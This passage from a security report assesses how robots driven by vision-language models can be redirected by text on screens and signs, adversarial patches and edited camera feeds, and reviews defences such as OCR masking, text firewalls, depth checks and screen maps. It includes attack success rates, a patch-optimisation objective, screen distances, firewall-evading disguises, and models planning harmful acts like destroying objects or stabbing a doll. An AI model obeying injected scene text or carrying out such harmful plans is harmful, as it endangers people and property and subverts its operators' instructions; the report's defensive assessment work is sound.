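Ling and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with ten models, over 100 user requests and tasks that included answering questions and planning. Most attack success rates were above 70%, and several reached 98%. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, at 16% to 35%, which they attribute to poorer reading of text in images. At a 60-degree viewing angle, however, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 61% and 76% of cases in the two simulated environments but in only 12% with the real vehicle. Results from simulated signs may therefore be too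 high for robots that pass a screen at an angle.

Using the robot's name made a message more effective. In a small demonstration, the researchers gave four chat models a name and a question about an image that contained an instruction. Two models obeyed the instruction when it included no name, none when it used a wrong name, and all four when it used the right one. The main experiments gave every model the same name and used it in the messages, so their rates apply to an attacker who knows what the robot is called. That is a fair assumption in a lobby, since many service robots have their name printed on the casing or announce it to visitors.

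The language of the message affected the success rate for most models. Instructions in Chinese, French or Spanish redirected GPT-4o in 87% to 88% of cases, compared with 95% in English. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rate fell from 98% in English to between 19% and 24% in the other three languages. Burbano and colleagues also redirected a driving planner with signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English. Someone checking a building's screens for suspicious messages could miss one in a language they cannot read.

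### Scenes without a competing instruction

In the experiments so far, the robot usually had a task from its operator. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, tested a robot whose only instruction was a request written in the scene. They call this attack an indirect environmental jailbreak. A jailbreak is an attack that makes a model do something its developer tried to make it refuse, such as damaging property or hurting an animal.

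The test covered 3,957 harmful requests in 544 simulated indoor scenes. Software tuned each request, suggested a place for it and pasted it into the image as if it were on a wall, a table, the ground or the camera lens. A VLM wrote a plan, and GPT-4o judged whether the attack had succeeded and how severe the harm would be. Overall, the attacks succeeded 75% of the time against Qwen3-VL-Plus, 59% against GPT-4o, 56% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 32% against DeepSeek-VL2, 30% against GLM-4.5 and 21% against Claude 3.5.

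GPT-4o's success rate varied with the kind of harm requested. It produced a successful plan for 74% of the requests to destroy objects, 50% of those to hurt a living thing and 43% of those to invade someone's privacy. The location of the text made almost no difference, with rates between 73.6% and 75.2% on the four surfaces. However, the pasted text was readable in more than nine out of ten images, so the position of a real screen may still matter.

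The most useful result for an assessor is Li and colleagues' comparison of harmful requests given directly to the model with the same requests written into the scene. The direct requests, without any tuning of the wording, succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 57% for those in the scene. Safety training that works on a user's words may therefore work less well on words in an image. A developer's evidence that a robot refuses dangerous commands from its user does not establish that it would refuse the same commands written on a wall.

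These rates do not measure how often a robot follows a sign over its operator, because the tests included no operator's instruction. They apply best to a robot that is idle or has a loose standing instruction, such as to be helpful to anyone in the room. The rates are also somewhat uncertain because the automatic judge, GPT-4o, evaluated its own plans as well as those of other models. The software tuned its requests on a model from the Qwen family, which may partly explain why Qwen3-VL-Plus was the most vulnerable.

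A second test did include ordinary user tasks, and the text in the scene was meant to stop the robot from doing them. An attacker could use a lobby screen for this kind of attack on availability. The share of tasks planned successfully fell from 53% to 13% for GPT-4o, from 60% to 14% for Qwen3-VL-Plus, from 22% to 14% for Claude 3.5 and from 12% to 10% for DeepSeek-VL2. The last two models rarely planned the tasks successfully even without the text, so their small drops do not show that they resisted it well.

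### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table brings the main results together. Where a study ran several kinds of test, each has its own row.

| Study and medium | System | Amount of testing | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samarakoon and colleagues: printed notes in photographs | Three VLM planners for a robot arm | 5,670 trials, including controls | Item and basket matched the note's aim | 27.0% on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B |
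| Burbano and colleagues: tuned signs pasted into images | Landing, driving and tracking planners | Just over 100 images | Model gave the attacker's chosen answer | 71% to 92% on GPT-4o, 51% to 93% on InternVL |
| Burbano and colleagues: printed signs | Planner of a small real vehicle | Number of photographs not reported | Command to proceed | 88% and 93% on GPT-4o, 54% and 42% on InternVL |
| Burbano and colleagues: simulated sign | Flying drone in simulation | Number of runs not reported | Landing on the unsafe roof | 92% |
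| Iranmanesh and Liu: simulated stickers | Modified household robot | 59 selected episodes | Failure attributable to the sticker | 67.8% |
| Ling and colleagues: text in simulated scenes | Ten VLMs | Over 100 user requests | Attacker's word appeared in the answer | 16% to 98% |
| Ling and colleagues: real screen | Planner of a wheeled vehicle, six VLMs | Number of trials not reported | Attacker's word appeared in the answer | 98% on five models, 5% on Llama 3.2 90B |
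| Li and colleagues (Shawshank): text pasted into simulator images | Six VLM planners with no user instruction | 3,957 harmful requests | GPT-4o judged the attack successful | 21% to 75% |

An average of the last column would have no clear meaning, because the studies count different events. Getting a model to use a chosen word in an answer is much easier than getting a drone to land on the wrong roof. The attackers' effort also differs: Samarakoon and colleagues included notes that never worked in their average, while Burbano and colleagues kept only the signs that a search had selected. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between 27.0% and 81.8% for GPT-4o, even if the model were equally easy to mislead in both tasks.

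Averaging the two Qwen results would give 40%, a misleading figure that represents neither test. Qwen3-VL-32B was the most resistant model in the paper-note study, at 5.0%, and Qwen3-VL-Plus was the most vulnerable in the Shawshank study, at 75%. The two are different versions of the model, but the Shawshank study also used conditions that should favour the attack, with tuned text and no other instruction for the robot to follow. If Qwen resisted the paper notes largely because it did not attend to them, it would be expected to become vulnerable once the text was the main request in the scene.

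An assessor should start from the row that most resembles the robot in question, then list the differences. For a delivery robot with a VLM planner and a clear task, the paper-note study is relevant because text in the scene conflicted with the operator's instructions, but it used fixed notes and a robot arm. The real-screen test is relevant because it used a screen and a moving vehicle, but its measure of success was lenient. Neither study predicts how the delivery robot would behave. Together they are good reason to test it with a real screen, several kinds of message, and a blank screen for comparison.

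The tests are also worth repeating because the models are old. None of these studies used a model released in 2026, and the real-screen test used models from 2024. Newer models may reject the simpler notes. The recent commercial models that Chen and colleagues tested on documents resisted most instructions in plain language, though they followed tuned text far more often. The general weakness remains in newer models, since GPT-6 Astra and two other recent models obeyed most of the emails that Sun and Zhang planted for robot-controlling agents.

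Improvements to the models could make some planners easier to attack. Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently resisted many messages because it read them poorly, and Qwen because it gave them little attention. A successor that reads small or slanted text more accurately would lose that protection unless its developer had also trained it to distinguish which text it may follow. So even an update that the supplier describes only as an improvement in vision is a reason to repeat the tests.

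## What tests with computed images have found

A computed image can change what a VLA does without containing any readable words. Four studies from November 2025 to November 2026 tested adversarial patches against models that control robot arms. Most of the patches only made tasks fail, but one kind also made the arm perform a movement the attacker had chosen. All four studies used simulated or printed patches, so their results apply to screens only by inference.

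### How a patch changes a movement

A patch's pixels change the features, which are the lists of numbers that a VLA's visual encoder extracts from each part of the camera image. If the features change enough, the action head produces a different movement.

Part of the effect may come through attention, the weighting that links words in the instruction to areas of the image. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, a June 2026 study, patches shifted the area most strongly linked to a word such as "bowl" away from the real bowl. The arm's first movement after the patch appeared was usually 30 to 60 degrees off the direction it would have taken without the patch. But the shift in attention might accompany the wrong movement without causing it.

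Like the tuned signs in *CHAI*, a useful patch has to work in many scenes. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) define this goal in *When Robots Obey the Patch*. In the notation used so far, the attacker looks for the patch δ* that solves:

δ* = argmax_δ E[J(π(l, P(o, δ, T)))], subject to area(δ) ≤ ρ

Here P adds the patch δ to camera image o at position and angle T, and ρ is the largest area the patch may cover. E is the average over scenes, instructions, positions and angles. J is the attacker's score for the resulting action, and the choice of J determines whether the patch only disrupts the robot or directs it.

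### Disruption and control

In an untargeted attack, J rewards any large departure from the robot's normal behaviour, so the attack succeeds if the task fails. In a targeted attack, J rewards an action the attacker chose, such as staying still or moving forward, so only this type of attack resembles a command.

*Hidden in Plain Sight*, from August 2026, made targeted patches with a diffusion model, a type of AI that generates pictures. The main tests ran OpenVLA on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives the averages.

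| Measure | No patch | Patch made with full access to the model | Patch made by querying the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that failed | 23.5% | 100% | 86.0% |
| Steps that matched the attacker's chosen action | 25.0% | 82.0% | 67.3% |

The study's attack success rate, in the first row, counts failures of any kind. The second row is better evidence of control, but it also needs to be compared with the no-patch column. The chosen action appears to have been staying still, which the arm did in a quarter of its steps without a patch. The patches therefore raised that share by 57 and 42 percentage points. An ordinary picture of the same size raised the failure rate to 39.5%, so some of the failures came from having something new in view.

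These patches made the arm repeat one simple movement. None made it choose a different object and deliver it somewhere else, as a written order might. The result suggests that an attacker with a patch could realistically aim to stop a robot, but it is not evidence that the attacker could send the robot to a side door.

The attacker without full access needed about 205,000 queries to make one patch at the default setting. Someone could collect that many responses from a copy of the model, but not by watching a robot in a lobby. In one test, using a sixteenth as many queries lowered the failure rate from 100% to 49%.

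The patches made with the diffusion model also looked more like ordinary pictures than earlier patches did, so a building manager who checks advertisements for strange patterns might miss one. The researchers used automatic image-quality scores to measure how ordinary the patches looked and did not ask people to spot them.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that an attacker can place under a particular object to make the robot fail with that object, though the patch does not specify a movement. The researchers tested it on five policies in six tasks that involved two movable objects, with the patch under the second. The robots completed 10 of 300 attempts with one version of the patch and 7 of 300 with another. In 87% and 90% of the failed attempts, respectively, the robot still handled the first object correctly.

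This is selective disruption, which falls between making a task fail and giving a command. The selectivity may be weaker than it looks, because the robot may have finished with the first object before the patch had much effect. Liu, Lin and colleagues do not report a matching test with the patch under the first object.

### Policies the attacker has never seen

A patch transfers if it was computed on one model and also works on another. Transfer matters because the attacker may have no access to the model in a commercial robot but can download an open one. Lu and colleagues computed their patches on OpenVLA, then tested the unchanged patches on other models in LIBERO.

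The results depended on how closely the models were related. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA. The success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four LIBERO task sets fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. For OpenVLA-OFT models trained on a single task set, the average fell from 97.0% to 43.5%. The success rate of π0, which has a different design and different training data, fell only from 92.0% to 86.0%.

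Lu and colleagues also report success rates of 40.25%, 61.5% and 83.5% in a "physical" setting. Here, "physical" means that they computed the patch on a model trained with footage of real robots, but they still tested it in simulation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* uses the word in the same way.

Liu, Lin and colleagues achieved much stronger transfer to π0. They had full access to FastWAM, a world-action model, but none to the other four policies. The table gives success rates over 400 simulated attempts for each policy and condition. It includes only one of their two patches, but the other's results were within five percentage points of those shown.

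| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (full access) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 26.0% |

The attack method explains only part of the large gap between the two studies' results for π0. Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested Lu and colleagues' method in their own set-up, computing the patch on FastWAM and placing it under the object. That patch reduced π0's success rate to 49.0%. Even a random pattern in the same position reduced it to 76.25%, which is lower than either result Lu and colleagues obtained for π0 with a computed patch. The patch's position and size, and the model used to compute it, therefore seem to matter a great deal.

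Position also had a large effect in a direct comparison. The five policies succeeded in 24% to 50% of attempts when Liu, Lin and colleagues put their patches under the object, and in 50% to 91% when they moved the patches to three fixed places on the table. A patch that fails a transfer test in the background might still have a much stronger effect close to the task.

Transfer is possible because different models represent images in partly similar ways. Lu and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one model's features from another's. A change to an image that greatly alters the first model's features will often alter the second's too. Keeping a robot's model secret is therefore weak protection, particularly if the manufacturer built it on an open one.

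### Printed patches on real arms

All four studies also tried printed patches on real robots, but only one gives success rates.

| Study | Attacker's access | Test on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | Full access to the target model, or queries to it | One task; the arm stopped while the patch was in view; no trial count |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | Full access to one model, none to the other four | The patches disrupted tasks; the main paper gives no figures |
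| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* | Some internal information from the target model | The two tasks described earlier, with 50 trials per condition; success fell by 60 and 50 percentage points |
| Lu and colleagues | Full access to one model, none to the target | Three tasks, three times each; every attempt failed |

The 50-trial test is the strongest evidence that a patch can still work when printed and seen by a real camera under ordinary lighting, but it compared the patch only with an empty scene. In simulation, a random patch lowered FastWAM's performance by an average of 33 percentage points, so any busy pattern on an 18 cm card might account for part of the drops of 60 and 50 points on the real arm. A fair test would include a plain card and a card with a random pattern.

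The same study also limited the attacker to the first 10 to 40 camera images of a task. The researchers computed each patch from those images and tested whether it disrupted the rest of the task. In simulation, OpenVLA failed in 58.7% of attempts on average with patches computed from 10 images, and in 81.0% with patches computed from 30. These figures include the tasks that OpenVLA would have failed without the patch, which were 23.5% in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The attack also relied on the target model's attention weights, and the study did not test transfer to unseen policies.

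### Moving the patch to a screen

None of these four studies displayed a patch on a screen in front of a robot arm. Such a patch might fail, because in the vehicle-mounted screen study, patches computed without allowing for the display stopped working on it altogether.

A screen would give the attacker more control over timing than a printed patch. In the real-robot test in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed when someone took it away and stopped again when it returned. A screen could show and hide the patch without anyone approaching the robot. The attacker could also replace the patch when the robot's task changed. In the June 2026 study, computing a patch from 30 images took about 50 seconds on one data-centre processor. That may be too slow to affect a short task already under way, but if the robot repeats the task all day, the attacker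 could use the patch on a later run.

The simulated attacks kept the patch in place for most or all of each attempt, so how long it would have to stay on the screen is unknown. FastWAM produces actions in chunks of 32, so a single image showing the patch could affect more than one action. But the arm in *Hidden in Plain Sight* resumed its task once the patch was gone, so a brief flash might cause only a pause.

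The screen would also change the patch's appearance. Liu, Lin and colleagues varied brightness and contrast while computing their patch, which should help it work on a display. Patches from *Hidden in Plain Sight* still caused failure in 98% to 100% of attempts after the researchers added noise or reduced the number of colours. Neither test reproduced a screen's glare, flicker or loss of contrast at an angle. A bright screen might also make the camera darken the rest of the scene, which could disrupt the robot whatever the screen showed. Comparing the patch with an ordinary picture at the same brightness would separate the effect of the patch from that of the brightness.

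The share of the image that a screen must fill gives a rough idea of how close it must be to affect the robot. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, where the attacker had full access to the model, the failure rate was 77% when the patch covered 2% of the image and 99% when it covered 5%. The patches that Lu and colleagues transferred to OpenVLA-OFT needed more space. Task success fell from 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 61.5% at 5% and 20.75% at 10%.

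With the camera from the earlier calculation (focal length 600 pixels, image 640 by 480 pixels), a 42-inch screen facing it fills 5% of the image at about 3.4 metres and 10% at about 2.4 metres. A phone with a 7 by 15 cm screen has to be within about 50 cm to fill 5% and about 35 cm to fill 10%. These distances are only a starting point, because a wall screen is usually behind the objects the robot is handling, where patches tended to have less effect. A display built into a worktop is a greater concern, since it could show a patch directly under whichever object the attacker wanted the robot to mishandle.

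### Edited camera images

A false picture can also contribute to harm by hiding the danger of an operator's instruction. Robocurve's RoboSpoof experiment, announced in November 2026, tested edited camera images as well as blurred ones. ASCII.jp reports that the models attempted the unsafe task in 97% of trials with edited images (291 of 300), compared with 27% with the original images.

Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes the edits, in which a doll became an apple, a toaster became a pot, and chemical containers got the labels of ordinary drinks. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each used three low-resolution cameras. The researchers repeated each combination of model, task and image type 12 times, so the 300 trials for each image type cover only 25 combinations of model and task.

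The researchers gave the dangerous orders themselves rather than placing them in the images. Stabbing an apple would be harmless, so a model could refuse only if it recognised the doll, which the edit had removed from its view.

The 27% figure is not a general rate for unedited images either. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* covers an earlier Robocurve test, from September 2026, with unaltered images. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted the unsafe task in 158 of 160 trials, excluding those for a task that involved stabbing a doll. On the doll task, Claude refused all 20 times and GPT-6 Astra never refused. The 97% in the headline is unrelated to the figure for edited images. Both experiments counted attempts, and many attempts fail. In September, Claude completed 34 of the 80 tasks it attempted and GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 97.

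Editing the camera feed gives an attacker much more power than controlling a screen. The researchers could change any part of the picture before the model received it. Someone with a screen can add a picture of an apple to the room, but the real doll remains visible to any camera with a clear view of it. To edit the feed, an attacker would need access to the robot's camera, network or software, which the lobby threat model assumes they do not have. The 97% figure is therefore relevant to the security of the camera connection but does not estimate what someone could achieve with a lobby screen.

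## Defences at the camera and image stage

Software that runs between the camera and the model can remove a screen's message before the model processes it. If g is the function that does this, the robot acts on a filtered image:

a_t = π(l, g(o_t))

A robot's operator can often add the image filter g without changing the model, and the filter works the same way whether or not the model would have obeyed the injected message. But the filter has to find the message first, and it may also remove things the robot needs to see.

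### Covering all text

The simplest filter covers all text in the image. Samarakoon and colleagues ran OCR on each photograph of their sorting table, painted a plain colour over every region where OCR found text, and gave the masked image to the planner with the operator's original command. No attack succeeded in the 5,400 trials with hostile notes. Without masking, attacks using the same notes had succeeded 1,105 times.

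The number of trials overstates the evidence, because the software had to find text in only 60 different photographs (20 notes in three arrangements). Fifteen of them showed notes that never worked anyway, so the results would not reveal a miss there. A detector that missed the text in 5% of photographs would still have about a 10% chance of finding it in all of the other 45. The notes were also clearly printed and always in the same place, and nobody had designed them to evade the masking.

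A screen is likely to be a harder test because an attacker who controls it can vary the size, typeface and colours to search for text that the planner can read but the OCR software cannot find. The software also has to succeed on every image the planner receives. If it found a message in 95% of images, and misses were independent, at least one uncovered message would reach the planner in 64% of 20-image encounters. Misses probably cluster in practice, but it would be sensible to keep a region covered for some time after the software first finds text there.

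Masking also removes floor numbers, door signs and shelf labels. In the study's control trials, the models did their task as well with masking as without it, but the task was sorting plastic fruit, which requires no reading. A delivery robot could work with full masking if it navigated by map. A separate program could read the few things the robot needs and accept only a fixed format, such as a number between 0 and 12 from the lift's floor indicator, so that a sentence on the lobby screen would not reach the model.

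### Covering only suspicious text

TaCo-Guard is a filter that tries to remove hostile text and keep the rest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Devil in the Lens* for smart glasses that let the wearer ask a VLM about the scene ahead. They put printed messages in real indoor settings, took more than 200 photographs with Meta's glasses and tested 12 VLMs.

The filter first uses OCR software to find and read each piece of text. A small language model then scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a hostile instruction. If the score is above 0.7, the filter blurs that part of the image. The VLM receives the altered image with the wearer's question.

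The table shows the attack success rate before and after filtering on three of the six tasks. The last row is an average of the published figures for all 12 models.

| Model | Refused to analyse the scene | Gave the wrong exit direction | Called a hazardous path safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% → 12% | 0% | 62% → 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% → 4% | 23% → 0% | 88% → 8% |
| GPT-4o | 35% → 4% | 0% | 62% → 12% |
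| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% → 15% | 100% → 12% | 100% → 15% |
| Average of 12 models | 34% → 4% | 37% → 3% | 49% → 8% |

These are large reductions, but each figure probably comes from only about 26 images, since most of the published rates are multiples of 1/26. The remaining failures matter most in the last column, where a wrong answer could send someone towards a staircase.

Qwen3-VL-235B followed every message on these three tasks without the filter, so its 12% to 15% attack success rate with the filter suggests that roughly one message in seven or eight was still readable. Claude Sonnet 4's 23% is higher than this estimate. Some of its failures may have been ordinary mistakes about the stairs, which the measure would also count as successful attacks.

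Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their messages were fairly explicit. A false notice that reception has moved contains no instruction, so it might well score below 0.7. The scoring model also has to process the hostile text, which gives an attacker a second model to mislead. The researchers expect the filter to do little harm to ordinary use because it covers only selected text, but they report no measurements. Attacks can also be written in other languages, as their Chinese and German messages were, so the OCR software has to cover every language the planner can read.

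Their second defence works inside the VLM's visual encoder. It compares the features of the original image with those of the image that TaCo-Guard has cleaned. Where a part of the image, k, differs unusually strongly between the two, the defence pulls its features towards the clean version:

z′_k = z_k + α_k (z_k^clean − z_k)

Here z_k is the original feature, z_k^clean is its counterpart from the cleaned image, and α_k sets how far to move between them. The aim is to weaken the message without losing everything around it. The method requires access to the model's internals, which operators who rent a commercial model over the internet do not have.

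The researchers tested this defence on two models and one task. The rate of wrong exit directions fell from 34.6% to 7.6% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8% to zero on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TaCo-Guard alone gave the same figures, so the defence added no measurable protection in this test. This is unsurprising, because a message that TaCo-Guard misses appears in both images and leaves no difference to correct.

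### Filtering text after recognition

Some robots pass the text from OCR to a language model that never receives the image. A filter can then check that text. Dorzhiev (2026) built such a filter in *RIPA* for a simulated wheeled robot that reads a label, asks a language model what to do and drives to zone A or zone B.

The filter, which he calls a firewall, has two stages. The first uses fixed rules to look for suspicious words and formatting. It immediately blocks any message that names both zones, passes text that triggers no rule straight to the robot's language model, and sends other suspicious text to the second stage, where another language model classifies it as safe or malicious. If the second stage fails for any reason, the firewall blocks the message.

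The attacks succeeded 83.5% of the time on average across five language models without the firewall, and none that matched a known pattern succeeded with it. Dorzhiev then disguised the attacks in 19 ways and tried each disguise 30 times. Of these 570 attempts, 58 (10.2%) sent the robot to the wrong zone.

That average understates the risk from an attacker who knows the firewall, because two of the disguises produced all 58 successes. One worked in 30 of 30 attempts and the other in 28 of 30, so an attacker who found either would succeed almost every time. Three other disguises got past the firewall, but the robot's language model did not act on them, so the firewall's miss rate was higher than 10.2%. In every successful attack, the first stage passed the message as clean, and the second stage never checked it.

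The rule about naming two zones stopped 11 of the 19 disguises. An earlier evaluation with a simplified first stage had put the success rate at 52.6%. But the rule suits this experiment unusually well, because the label on the object was the robot's instruction to go to zone A, and most of the attacks kept that wording and added a second destination. If an operator sent a robot to reception, a lobby screen could redirect it to the side door without mentioning reception. To catch that, a filter would have to compare the screen's text with the operator's instruction.

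The same rule could block legitimate notices, such as one that gives directions to two departments. The firewall blocked none of the 20 harmless commands in the test, but each named only one zone. The sample is small even for single-zone commands, since a filter that wrongly blocked one in ten of them would have a 12% chance of passing all 20.

Dorzhiev also made five images of text, one harmless and four hostile, and the firewall handled all five correctly. One of the hostile images was slightly blurred, but the OCR software recovered the whole message. A defence that relies on blurring, such as TaCo-Guard, must therefore blur heavily, and painting over the text seems safer.

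Like the OCR defences tested on document images, a firewall of this kind cannot protect a planner that also receives the camera image.

### Recognising a display as a display

If a robot could detect the screens in its view, it could treat everything on them as untrusted. Several physical properties distinguish a screen from the scene it depicts, though researchers have studied most of them outside robotics.

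#### Depth and movement

A screen is flat even when its picture shows a solid object. In *PointVLA*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this difference with real robot arms that packed laundry detergent from a conveyor belt. They replaced the detergent with a screen showing a photograph of it, which looked much like the real thing to the camera above the belt.

OpenVLA and DexVLA, two VLAs that used only ordinary images, tried to pick up the photograph, and DexVLA kept trying in a loop. PointVLA, which is DexVLA with added input from a depth camera, did not reach for it. The depth camera's point cloud, a set of measured positions in space, showed that nothing stood where the detergent should have been.

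This is direct evidence from a real robot and a real screen, but the paper does not report the number of trials, and nobody tried to fool the depth camera. The added input did not seem to harm ordinary work. Over 11 attempts at the full packing task, PointVLA completed an average of 2.36 of the five steps, compared with 1.72 for DexVLA. However, PointVLA is a trained policy, not a separate safety check, so it may not behave the same way with a different object.

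A moving robot can also estimate depth with one ordinary camera. When the camera moves sideways by a distance b, a point at depth Z shifts across the image by:

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × b / Z

In the earlier example, where the camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and moves 10 cm, everything on a screen 3 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. In a real corridor, objects 3 metres away would also shift by 20 pixels, but those 10 metres away would shift by only 6. If what looks like a corridor moves as one flat sheet, the robot is probably looking at a picture.

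Face-recognition systems have long used this cue to reject photographs. *An Overview of Face Liveness Detection* (2014) notes that the cue requires video and works poorly when there is little movement. A robot arm with a fixed camera would therefore gain little from it. A screen that tracked the robot's position could also shift parts of its picture to imitate depth. Two cameras recording at the same time would be harder to deceive, because an ordinary screen shows both the same picture.

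Depth does nothing against a written order. A real notice is as flat as a screen, and so is a real stop sign.

#### GhostBusters

Nassi and colleagues, who stopped a Tesla with a stop sign shown for half a second, also built GhostBusters, a detector for such phantom signs. It examines each road sign that a car's ordinary detector reports. Four small neural networks check whether the sign's location is plausible, whether its surface looks real, whether its brightness is normal, and how it moves between frames. A fifth combines their outputs to classify the sign as real or fake.

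The researchers collected images of real signs by driving through city streets at night, and images of phantoms by driving past signs they had projected onto nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same job detected 97.6%. Phantom attacks on seven existing road-sign detectors succeeded between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time. Adding GhostBusters cut the success rate to below 1% on average. It took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics processor.

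The team also attacked GhostBusters with eight methods, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of its networks. The combined detector was, on average, more than 50% more accurate than any of its four parts alone. An attacker has to fool several checks at once, and some of them depend on physical facts that the attacker cannot easily change, such as the surface behind a projection.

These results may not carry over to screens. Bricks or leaves distort a projected sign, but a screen is smooth and produces its own light. A picture of a stop sign also moves like a real one, because both are flat. Detecting a stop sign in the corner of an advertisement would probably depend mostly on the network that checks the sign's surroundings. A robot in a lobby would also need new training images, and there is no standard list of where lobby notices belong.

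Lin, Yan and colleagues (2024) later proposed *PhaDe*, another phantom detector for vehicles. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a study of fooling face recognition, argues that driving and face recognition systems share a weakness because both can lose track of depth. It adds that, without a defence, sharper sensors make a system easier to fool with a good picture. Upgrading the camera would therefore not replace a depth check.

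#### Polarised light, flicker and moiré

A liquid-crystal screen has a polarising filter at the front, so most of its light vibrates in one direction. A camera behind a second polarising filter therefore records the screen as bright or dark depending on the filter's angle. The robot can measure the difference for each part of the image:

P = (I_max − I_min) / (I_max + I_min)

I_max and I_min are the highest and lowest brightness as the filter turns. P is close to 1 for a typical liquid-crystal screen and close to 0 for matt paper.

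Some screens have an extra layer that changes the polarisation so that people in polarised sunglasses can read them, and large video walls made of separate lamps do not polarise their light. Reflections from glass or a polished floor can also be polarised and cause false alarms. *Robotic Perception of Transparent Objects* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) discusses polarised imaging as an aid to seeing transparent objects. Such a sensor might also pick out screens, but this is an inference from optics.

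A detector could find screens that polarisation misses by looking for the bands that flicker leaves in camera images. *Virtual Reality for Robots* (2019) lists partly drawn pictures among the obstacles to deceiving a robot's camera with a display, and suggests using a display that refreshes much faster than the camera. The detector would need short exposures, and it could mistake flickering room lights for a screen. A screen that flickers 120 times a second may look steady to a camera that takes exactly 30 images a second, because each image catches the same point in the cycle.

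Moiré is a pattern of broad bands that appears when two fine grids with slightly different spacing overlap. *Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) mentions the ripples that appear when someone photographs a digital display from certain positions. In that case, the two grids are the screen's pixels and the camera's pixels. If each screen pixel spans p camera pixels, the bands are about p / |p − 1| camera pixels apart, so p = 1.05 gives a band every 21 camera pixels.

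The effect is strongest when p is close to 1, which for many robots happens only at very short range. With a 600-pixel focal length, the pixels of a 42-inch high-definition television, about 0.5 mm apart, have the same spacing in the image as the camera's own pixels at a distance of 30 cm. For a video wall with lamps 4 mm apart, this happens at 2.4 metres. Farther away, each camera pixel averages several screen pixels and the bands fade. *Through the Lens* (2025), which tested detectors of AI-generated video on footage filmed from screens, found signs that some types of display produce stronger moiré than others. Moiré might therefore help a robot detect a screen at close range, but a screen could be present without it.

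#### Maps of known screens

If the locations of a building's screens are known, an operator can mark them on the robot's map. The robot then uses its own position to calculate where each screen should appear in the camera image, and masks that area. This works for every type of display and any content, including arrows and computed patterns. The operator can also leave a lift's floor indicator readable while masking the advertising screen beside it.

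The covered area needs a margin because a 2-degree error in the robot's estimate of its heading shifts the screen about 21 pixels from its expected place with the same camera, or about 10 cm at 3 metres. A map also cannot include a passer-by's phone, a screen moved that morning, or a reflection of a known screen in a glass door. The argument for this defence comes from geometry and ordinary robot navigation, so an operator should test it on site before relying on it.

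The table summarises where the evidence for each method comes from.

| Method | Where researchers have used it | Status for screens near robots | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured depth | Real robot arms with a picture on a screen (Li, Zhu and colleagues) | Tested, without a reported number of trials | No help against written text |
| Movement between images | Driving and face recognition | Plausible transfer | Needs a moving camera or scene |
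| GhostBusters | Projected road signs seen from a car | Plausible transfer, with new training | Screens lack some signs of projection |
| Polarised light | Detecting transparent objects | Inference from optics | Varies with the type of screen |
| Flicker | Known as an obstacle to deceiving cameras | Inference from camera timing | Exposure and timing can hide it |
| Moiré | Video authentication and tests of deepfake detectors | Plausible at close range | Fades with distance |
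| Map of screens | Builds on ordinary robot navigation | Inference from geometry | Misses phones and moved screens |

### Arrows, films and computed patches

An arrow, a film of a person pointing and an adversarial patch usually contain no text for a mask to cover or a filter to score. Even if a patch resembled a few letters, they would not indicate what the patch does.

Covering a whole screen stops arrows and patches, but only once the robot has recognised the screen. If it hasn't, it needs a defence that detects the effect of a patch. General image processing does not seem to be enough. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reports that JPEG compression and blurring gave limited protection against patches computed from the first few images of a task.

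*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* uses the robot's joint angles to work out where its arm should appear in the image. The software then measures how much the visual encoder's features differ from that prediction. If the difference is below a threshold, the policy acts as usual.

If the disagreement exceeds the threshold, the software traces which parts of the image, other than the arm, contributed most to it. It hides those parts from the model one at a time until the disagreement falls below the threshold or the software reaches a set limit. The policy then acts on what remains. This could catch a patch with no readable content, but the camera must have the arm in view, which rules out many delivery robots. The defence might also miss a plainly written order or a simple arrow, because these might not disturb the model's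 picture of the arm.

*RECLAIM* (2026) finds a patch by combining the policy's attention with the way its actions respond to changes in the image. It then cleans the suspect region and checks again as the scene changes. The paper also describes an earlier method, BYOVLA, in which separate software identifies parts of the scene irrelevant to the task, tests whether the policy is sensitive to them, and edits them if it is. That approach could remove a wall screen from the image without identifying the kind of attack it shows. But a strong response from the policy may be appropriate, and an error could erase a real obstacle from the image.

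*CertVLA* takes a different approach and never has to find the patch. *CertVLA* (2026) uses a fixed set of masks, arranged so that at least one of them completely covers any patch up to a chosen size. The policy predicts an action with each mask, then with each pair of masks:

A_i = π(l, M_i(o_t))

A_ij = π(l, M_j(M_i(o_t)))

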